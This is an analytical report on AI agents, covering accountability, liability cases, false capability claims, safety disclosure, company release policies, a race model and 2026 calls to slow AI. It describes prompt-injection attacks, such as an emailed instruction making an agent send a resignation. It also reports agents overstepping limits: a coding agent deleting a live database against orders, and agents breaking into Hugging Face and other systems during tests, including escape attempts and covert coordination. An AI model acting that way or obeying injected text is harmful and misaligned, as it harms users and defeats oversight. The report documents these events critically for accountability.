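The name "agent" may matter more than "super intelligence", because it suggests that the software acts for itself. Timaite and Castelle argue that people attribute agency to one another, and to some things, according to the situation, and that it is not a property a program has, like memory or speed. They draw on anthropologists who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having duties to others.

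They applied this scheme to six influential definitions of agents from the 1990s. All six included some flexibility, but only one included any part of accountability, by allowing that an agent could owe another agent a favour. Timaite and Castelle think today's definitions largely omit accountability too. They ask whether a user would blame an agent, expect it to answer for its actions or exchange gifts with it. They argue that if these questions sound absurd, the software is not an agent in the social sense.

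Their practical worry is that companies could use the word "agent" to avoid blame. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its maker might present the deletion as the agent's decision. They call the use of legal personhood for this purpose "agency washing", which is different from the agent washing that Gartner complained about. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) similarly argues that attributing agency to AI puts accountability out of reach and hides the people who build and use it.

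In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. When he sought a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The chatbot could only give information, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply even more strongly to one that could issue tickets.

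Lawmakers had settled part of this question long before. In 1999, near the end of the first wave of software agents, American legal experts drafted a model law on electronic transactions that most states have adopted. Under this law, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no person reviews what it does, and the contract binds the people or companies using it. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that someone else shares the fault. The state's suit against OpenAI, over a break-in by the company's agents, may show how courts treat developers.

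Calling software an agent can make its maker easier to sue. Derek Mobley, who had been turned down for more than 100 jobs, claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the ordinary legal sense, because they had given it the task of rejecting applicants. The judge saw no reason to treat software's decisions differently from people's. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated.

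Sellers also use the word "agent" to claim rights. When Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site, Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same permissions as the user. A judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling in March 2026, though an appeals court put the order on hold. The dispute was over what Timaite and Castelle would call entitlement.

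Courts have therefore given little support to the idea that software can take the blame. A bigger danger may be that blame shifts to the nearest person, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and the driver two-thirds responsible, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

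An employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day could end up in the same position as the safety driver. The company can point out that a person approved the action, even if she had only three seconds to look at it.

From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will treat software as a product, so people will be able to claim compensation from its maker for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving negligence. The rules leave a large gap because they exclude purely financial losses. A traveller whose AI agent books the wrong flight, for example, would need to rely on her contract or on other laws.

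Timaite and Castelle prefer licensing, in which an authority decides what a system may do and who is responsible for it. California already licenses driverless cars this way, and has both granted and withdrawn permits. A licence for agents would be harder to design because a car only drives, while the same agent may book travel and edit a database.

### Whether autonomy can be measured

Timaite and Castelle also reject talk of "increasing" agency because, they argue, agency is not a quantity. They criticize researchers such as Alan Chan and his colleagues, who described harms from "increasingly agentic" systems in 2023, and OpenAI staff who wrote about degrees of "agenticness".

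These researchers can reply that they are measuring what affects how much harm an agent can do, not whether it deserves blame. An agent's makers can count how many steps it takes without approval, test how long a task it can finish, and list which accounts it can open and how much money it can spend. A mistaken purchase could close a small business if the agent can spend £50,000 without asking, but would be only a nuisance if its limit were £50.

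The two positions are compatible. Regulators can use measured autonomy to decide how much testing an agent needs, and leave the law to determine which people answer for it. Similarly, a dog's strength, speed and training affect whether it needs a muzzle, but its owner is still liable when it bites. Timaite and Castelle rightly warn against treating a high autonomy score as a reason to hold the maker less responsible.

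Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also object on technical grounds that models are still far from human-like agents because they generalise poorly beyond their training. Their evidence comes mainly from tests of older models such as GPT-4, and agents' progress since then has considerably weakened the objection. Their point about responsibility doesn't depend on this objection and, if anything, becomes more important as agents improve, because people will trust them with more.

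### Penalties for invented abilities

Regulators have punished some companies for claiming abilities their products didn't have. In one of the clearest cases, Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app nate, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. He was in effect promising an AI agent, and the claim helped raise about $42 million. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and federal prosecutors said that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were making the purchases by hand, and that the true rate of automation was close to zero.

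| Company | Claim | What US authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such ability | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Presto, a restaurant technology company | Voice AI took drive-through orders without staff | People had to help with most orders | Order to stop, no fine, 2025 |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | A "robot lawyer" could replace human ones | It never tested whether its work matched a lawyer's | $193,000 payment and notices to customers, 2025 |
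| nate | AI completed purchases by itself | Contract workers completed them | Business failed in 2023; founder charged in 2025 |
| Air AI | Its sales agents could replace human staff and make buyers rich | Earnings claims were false and refunds often refused | Ban on selling business opportunities, 2026 |

These cases can deter a start-up from making up a product, but the penalties are small compared with the sums that companies can raise with promises about AI. The cases also came late. When prosecutors charged Saniger, nate had been out of business for more than two years and its investors had lost nearly everything.

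The law is much weaker against claims about the future. Regulators could check whether nate's software was making purchases in 2021, but they can't easily prove that a chief executive was lying when he wrote that agents "may" join the workforce. A 1995 US law protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits if they carry suitable warnings. It doesn't protect forecasts made in a company's first public sale of shares, such as Anthropic's, but even then a vague forecast is hard to prove false. Companies therefore have a legal reason to make their boldest claims about what agents will do rather than what they do now.

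The race argument has also affected consumer protection. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the Trump administration's plan to remove burdens on AI. Under the same administration, however, the FTC sued Air AI over claims about its own product. The agency seems more willing to punish a company for lying about its product than for selling a tool that other people can use to deceive.

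### What regulators may have neglected

Some critics think grand visions of AI distract officials from ordinary problems. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They argue that warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from questions about work, and that both enthusiasts and pessimists created a sense of urgency that left little room for democratic choice. Belsunces Gonçalves likewise argues that promises of far-off general intelligence make regulation seem obsolete. But neither study measured how regulators spent their time.

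An experiment gives some reason to doubt the effect, at least among the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but remained just as concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But officials have limited staff and hearing time, so they may have to choose between subjects even if voters can worry about both.

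Regulators seem most likely to neglect automated decisions about ordinary people, such as who gets a job, a loan or housing. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by systems that make these decisions, but weakened it before it took effect. The EU postponed its requirements for similar uses while those for developers of general-purpose models went ahead. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove their case, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

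Promises about agents don't explain all of this. Trump opposed Colorado's law partly because he objected to its treatment of discrimination, and the EU's standards were late. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI, even where it stopped them from adding duties for developers. A researcher could test whether promises shifted regulators' attention by counting hearings, staff and enforcement cases by subject before and after the first agent programs appeared in spring 2023. The researcher could then check whether any changes followed company announcements or reported harms.

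## Whether agents have been deployed ahead of safety work

Few laws yet require a company to test an AI agent before releasing it, so companies mostly decide for themselves how much safety work to do first. Critics who accuse a company of doing too little can mean any of four things: it published no safety tests, it released an agent with a known weakness that nobody can fix, it loosened its own conditions for release because competitors were close behind, or its agent harmed people. The first three can happen without anyone getting hurt, and even a carefully tested agent can cause harm.

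Some safety work can only happen after a release, because customers use agents in ways that testers didn't anticipate. A release comes too early if the company skipped safety work it could have done beforehand, or gave the agent more access than its known weaknesses justified.

### What companies publish

Staufer and colleagues searched for safety information about the 30 agents in their index as of the end of 2025. They chose prominent agents, which could qualify by, for example, drawing at least 10,000 online searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Most of the developers could probably afford to test their agents and publish the results.

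| What public documents contained | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to report security flaws, or a reward for finding them | 18 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document about the agent, not only the model inside it | 4 |
| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |

Missing information doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and tested no agents themselves. HubSpot, for instance, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. But companies usually like to advertise good results, and only four sent substantive comments in the four weeks they had to correct their entries.

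Sellers could also point out that nearly all these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of their models. Those tests cover only part of the danger. For example, a test might show that a model reliably refuses to write fake invoices. If a software company then builds that model into an agent that pays bills, the agent might still pay a fake invoice that somebody else wrote, which the test didn't cover.

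The gaps in safety information were largest for the kinds of agent that work with the least supervision. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on business platforms and 60% of those on browser agents, compared with 44% for chat applications. They found no safety tests of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, which had the highest level of autonomy in the index. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

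The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls disclosure "dangerously lagging". The index supports the claim that disclosure is lagging, but it can't show how dangerous the lag is, because nobody has compared the harm done by agents with and without published tests.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Hijacking an agent through hidden instructions, the danger that concerned NIST, is usually called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's tests, in which an attacker emails the user instructions meant for the agent. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the attacker's email in the inbox, follows the instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

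Ordinary software avoids many such attacks by keeping instructions separate from data. A language model receives both as text, and training it to tell them apart doesn't always work. Filtering out suspicious phrases doesn't solve the problem either. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people.

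Agents can also undo older protections. Since 1995, browsers have stopped one website from reading another's data, so a recipe site in one tab can't see a bank balance in the next. An agent with access to both tabs could pass the balance to the recipe site. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026 and found that prompt injection could get around this protection in four.

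OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that the launch announcement gave few details about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to a safety document for an earlier product. Users soon demonstrated successful attacks, including one reported by Fortune (2025) in which buttons on a web page secretly copied something to the clipboard. Two months after the launch, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

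That wasn't necessarily reckless. People still fall for fraudulent emails after decades of warnings, and hardly anyone thinks companies should stop offering email. Whether it was reckless depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask for confirmation before some important actions, such as buying something, and users can run the agent without logging it in to their accounts. OpenAI also trained a model to invent attacks, test them on a simulated agent and improve them. It found the resignation attack, and OpenAI used its discoveries to train a more resistant agent, but that agent reached users about two months after the launch.

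Later models resist direct attacks much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from an automated attacker. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The security company NeuralTrust cites a resistance score of 0.910 for one such test, which presumably means that about 9% of the attacks worked. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different attacks, but attacks through tools matter for agents because agents do most of their work through tools.

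OpenAI also advises users not to give an agent broad requests, such as to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. The advice is sensible, but a universal assistant is attractive in large part because it could handle such requests. An agent that could only compare flights on a few approved websites would be much safer, but it would also be much further from what companies have promised.

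### Release conditions that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and both have made some of these rules depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI's original 2023 rules allowed it to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this limit. OpenAI can now release a model that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, as long as its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

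The new rules also cover the possibility that another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company must first confirm what the competitor has done, judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

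This clause prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than a careless competitor's, but allows it to lower them most of the way to that level. If a competitor's safeguards rated 3 out of 10, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 4. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

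OpenAI also made a change in 2025 that affects agents more directly. It had treated a model's autonomy as one of the main dangers that could trigger safeguards. It kept self-improvement in that group but moved long unsupervised tasks to a list of research topics, because it thought their dangers were not yet well enough understood. An agent's ability to work alone for days therefore doesn't trigger extra safeguards by itself, although its cybersecurity abilities still can.

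According to The Decoder, the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was also automating more of its tests to check models more often. A quick automated test may be enough for a danger the company already understands, but it is less likely to reveal an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. Its old policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not keep risks acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and stopped promising to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

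Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes promises to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider pausing, but it does not promise to.

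Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done little, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Semafor reports that an executive also told *TIME* it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But the new policy requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

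Anthropic's main worry was that if it paused while careless competitors continued, those competitors would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its rule largely because of what it expected competitors to do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why competitors might neglect safety. In the model, several companies race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The company with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so being careful slows a company down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

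A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a competitor wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the penalty for losing. If *e* is 0, a company doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two companies, *µ* is 1 and *e* is 0.8, and neither company knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level, *s*, each has a 50% chance of winning. If company A then reduces its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing raises A's expected payoff by *s* × *e*, so A gains 0.01 × 0.8*s*. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the half of cases where A would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005.

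If both companies start at a safety level of 0.9, A would gain 0.0072 from the cut, more than it would lose. If they start at 0.5, A would gain only 0.004 and should become more careful instead. The gain and loss are equal when 0.8*s* = 0.5, so both companies choose a safety level of 0.625, and the chance of a disaster is 37.5%.

With other penalties, the same calculation gives *s* = 0.5/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A larger penalty makes any increase in the chance of winning more valuable, while the downside of cutting safety stays the same, so companies accept more risk.

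| Penalty for losing (*e*) | Safety each company chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

In this model, promises can raise *e*, the penalty for coming second. A board told that the winner will take most of a $30 trillion market has more reason to fear losing. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 37.5%, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves the chance at zero. A promise may also attract more companies. With three competitors and a penalty of 0.8, each chooses a safety level of about 0.42, and the chance of disaster is 58%.

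Announcements can make the race more dangerous by revealing how close the competitors are. In the model, if both companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the penalty, *e*. When the penalty is 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.125. At that penalty, the chance of disaster averages 59% across all possible leads. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead similarly ties its caution to its lead.

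Armstrong and colleagues assume that no company can commit itself before the others choose. If company A could bind itself to full safety first, their assumptions would give these results:

| | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company commits | 0.625 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 0.38 |
| A commits, B ignores it | 1 | 0.625 | 30% | 0.30 |
| A commits, B responds | 1 | 0.89 | 7% | 0.50 |
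| Both commit | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.60 |

B responds by becoming more careful, because it no longer has to take such large risks to win. In this version of the model, one company's commitment makes the race much safer and also benefits that company. Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion, partly because it considered that a company that falls behind may lose the money and influence it needs for safety research. The model leaves this out. The result also depends on B believing A's commitment, and with many competitors, the others could keep racing each other.

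The model fits catastrophic risks better than everyday mistakes, because it assumes that one winner takes the prize and everyone suffers the disaster. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can move to a competitor, so competition can also make companies more careful.

### Harm during use and testing

Commercial agents have caused damage. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it not to change anything. He recovered the data. Replit apologised and introduced an automatic separation between test and live databases. Programmers have long treated this separation as a basic precaution, so Replit could have introduced it before releasing the agent.

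People can also use agents to attack others. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases.

The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three outside investigators later worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days.

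The same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during safety tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company described the impact as minimal.

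Several of these incidents happened during tests, when OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain the agents they were testing. Delaying a public release would not have prevented these failures, because a company's staff and test systems use a model before customers do.

Some of the safety work came afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. The Decoder reports that METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it.

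California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled, but its findings could help establish whether OpenAI failed to take precautions that were available before the test.

### Safety work that started early

Expectations about agents have also led people to start safety work before it was urgently needed. In early 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. GPT-4 was far from able to do this, and the test made sense mainly because people expected later models to be much more capable.

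Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, when language models were still mostly chatbots, to prepare for dangers that did not yet exist. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop the better filters it began using in May 2025 against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's. Expectations about powerful AI therefore helped lead Anthropic to promise to pause, and later to drop that promise. Some of these expectations came from people who were warning about AI rather than selling it.

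Promises about agents have also brought money and people into safety work. In 2023, OpenAI offered grants for research on agent safety and set up its Superalignment team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but former staff later told reporters that the team never received it.

Some releases have become more careful. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's risks and safeguards. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its next flagship model, then began with a limited preview in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to certain customers. Anthropic was already using the model heavily for its own coding and other agent work, so the restriction protected outsiders from misuse more than it protected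 Anthropic from the model's mistakes.

Anthropic's immediate reason for restricting Mythos was what the model could already do, especially in cybersecurity. Earlier promises may have encouraged the company to prepare such restrictions.

### Whether safety work has kept up

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and the available figures measure different things. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that the number of people working full time on AI safety grew about 40% a year, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. The number of papers on the inner workings of neural networks, one branch of safety research, has grown faster.

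Deployment has grown even faster by the available measures. Anthropic's yearly revenue and its number of large customers have each risen about twelvefold in roughly a year. These figures describe one unusually successful company, and not all of its customers use agents.

Safety work doesn't have to grow as fast as sales, because one improvement to a model can protect every customer who uses it. Computing power can also replace some human effort. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, with as much computing power as it used in some of its largest projects to refine models after initial training. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on its hardest test of direct attacks to a sixth of the earlier level.

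But even an improvement that large may not be enough. If a company cuts its agents' failure rate to a sixth while they do twelve times as much work, the number of failures still doubles. Average damage per failure may also rise, because customers give better agents access to more valuable accounts. Showing whether total harm is growing would require regular figures on how many tasks agents attempt, how often they fail and how much damage the failures cause, which counts of safety researchers or papers don't provide.

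### Promises, competition and ability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise enormous changes, yet the index shows that they publish more about safety than most sellers of business software. This suggests that bold promises don't make companies neglect safety disclosure. It doesn't prove that promises are harmless, because these three companies also have more money and face more public scrutiny.

Promises may have had more influence on the sellers of business software. In August 2025, Gartner urged software executives to hurry, and four months later business platforms had the largest gaps in the index. Companies in a hurry might well have postponed safety tests. To show that they did, a researcher would need to check whether the same companies published more about their earlier products. Those products often came with security certificates but few test results.

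Competition is the explanation with the most direct evidence for the changes to safety policies, because OpenAI wrote it into its rules and Anthropic gave it as a reason. Both companies have an interest in blaming competitors, since the alternative is to admit that they wanted to sell sooner. Promises about agents contributed indirectly by making the race look more valuable. They also helped Anthropic raise money for its huge computing contracts. The yearly payments would now make a long pause extremely expensive, though nobody outside the company has shown that they changed a safety decision.

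The incidents depended much more on the agents' ability than on their makers' promises, because an agent can't break into another company's computers without the skill to do so. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without users' authorisation more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence. The same persistence helps an agent finish a long task after several failed attempts.

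If companies had promised much less but agents had improved just as quickly, there would probably still have been prompt injection, competition and containment failures. Promises probably most affected how soon companies released general-purpose agents and how much access they encouraged users to give those agents. The best evidence would be internal records of why a company chose a launch date, and California's lawsuit could make some of OpenAI's records public.

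## Warnings of danger and pledges to slow down

In 2026, the leaders of several companies that had promised the most from AI agents also warned that AI was advancing too fast. Like a promise, a warning is a claim about the future that can move money and attention long before anyone can check it. If a chief executive says that his company's next model could break into a bank, the claim that makes the model seem dangerous to regulators also makes it seem very good to customers.

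### How criticism can feed hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian who objects to the obsession with innovation, named this problem "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that can't do what its sellers claim, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around a technology. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, admits that Vice's own technology journalists are often fond of criti-hype.

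Suppose a software company says its agent will replace accountants within two years, and a columnist replies that this would ruin a million families and the government must stop it. She disputes whether the change would be good, but she accepts that the agent can do the work, which is the claim that needed checking. Readers who distrust the company may trust her, so her column could help its sales more than another advertisement would. A critic who asked to watch the agent close one month's books would be a greater threat to the company.

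Accepting a seller's premises can also lead to the wrong rules. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces or voices. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation. A rule against that would not have helped a job applicant whom the software rated unenthusiastic. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to focus on harms that were already happening.

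Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg, has studied how warnings fed the excitement about ChatGPT. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, journalists wrote about their eerie behaviour, and newspapers portrayed technology giants as locked in battle. Warnings of an apocalypse followed. In March 2023, an open letter asked companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. A second statement, in May, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the president of the European Commission repeated it in a speech that September.

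Bareis concludes that any engagement with people who hype a technology, even criticism, gives them the attention they want. He would rather deny them a platform or challenge their right to speak for the future.

He shows convincingly that warnings and sales talk drew on the same picture of an all-powerful machine. His reading can't establish how much the warnings added to the boom, and he acknowledges that he did not look at investment. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users by February 2023, before either statement appeared, so the statements didn't start the boom. His advice could also silence people who are right. His 17 figures include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent computer scientists who weren't selling chatbots, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

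### Whether a useful warning can also be true

A company's motive for a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is correct. The warning can be right even if the company issues it cynically, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of it. A sincere company can also be mistaken.

Outsiders can judge a company's sincerity by how much it gives up when it issues a warning and whether anyone else can check its commitments. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to mean its warning or to only want attention. If the company signs an open letter, the outsider's confidence that it is sincere should rise only from 50% to 53%, because signing requires so little that perhaps 90% of sincere companies and 80% of cynical ones would do it. If the company instead gives inspectors a desk, a login and permission to publish, which perhaps 60% of sincere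 companies and 10% of cynical ones would do, the outsider's confidence should rise to 86%.

Whether the danger is real is a separate question, to be judged by evidence such as tests and incidents rather than by the company's word. The warnings of 2026 had a firmer basis than those of 2023, because agents had by then broken into another company's computers. Vinsel's complaint applies best to critics who accept an ability that nobody has demonstrated, and much less to a late-2026 warning about cyberattacks by agents.

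Anthropic's case shows why people still suspect a commercial motive behind such warnings. In early June, the company wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most capable AI models. Buntz noted in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026) that it had just raised $65 billion and confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as so capable that they are dangerous.

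The June post can't explain the $65 billion, because investors had already agreed to pay it. The post might have helped with the public sale in November, but if Anthropic believed that warnings of danger helped sell shares, it would presumably have emphasized them more in its prospectus. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He thought it played down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic uses warnings of doom as marketing, at least to investors, but its essays are more alarming than its prospectus, which also raises doubts about its sincerity.

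### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of a real risk that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

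They asked for the means to slow down but did not yet ask any company to do so. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The statement came from employees, but The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

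Signing required little of the companies and committed them to nothing that an outsider could check, but it may have made later agreements easier. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. If every company is privately worried but thinks its rivals are not, none of them will propose a slowdown. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

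On 3 September, five state lawmakers made the same request in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outside verification, because AI was likely to move faster than governments could. Public alarm grew a few days later when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future".

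### The calls of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and said that companies must slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was his alarm at the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

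Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to find out why and prevent it. This answers the serious objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time, but it doesn't show that a year or two would be enough.

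The essay proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, that all sides can verify.

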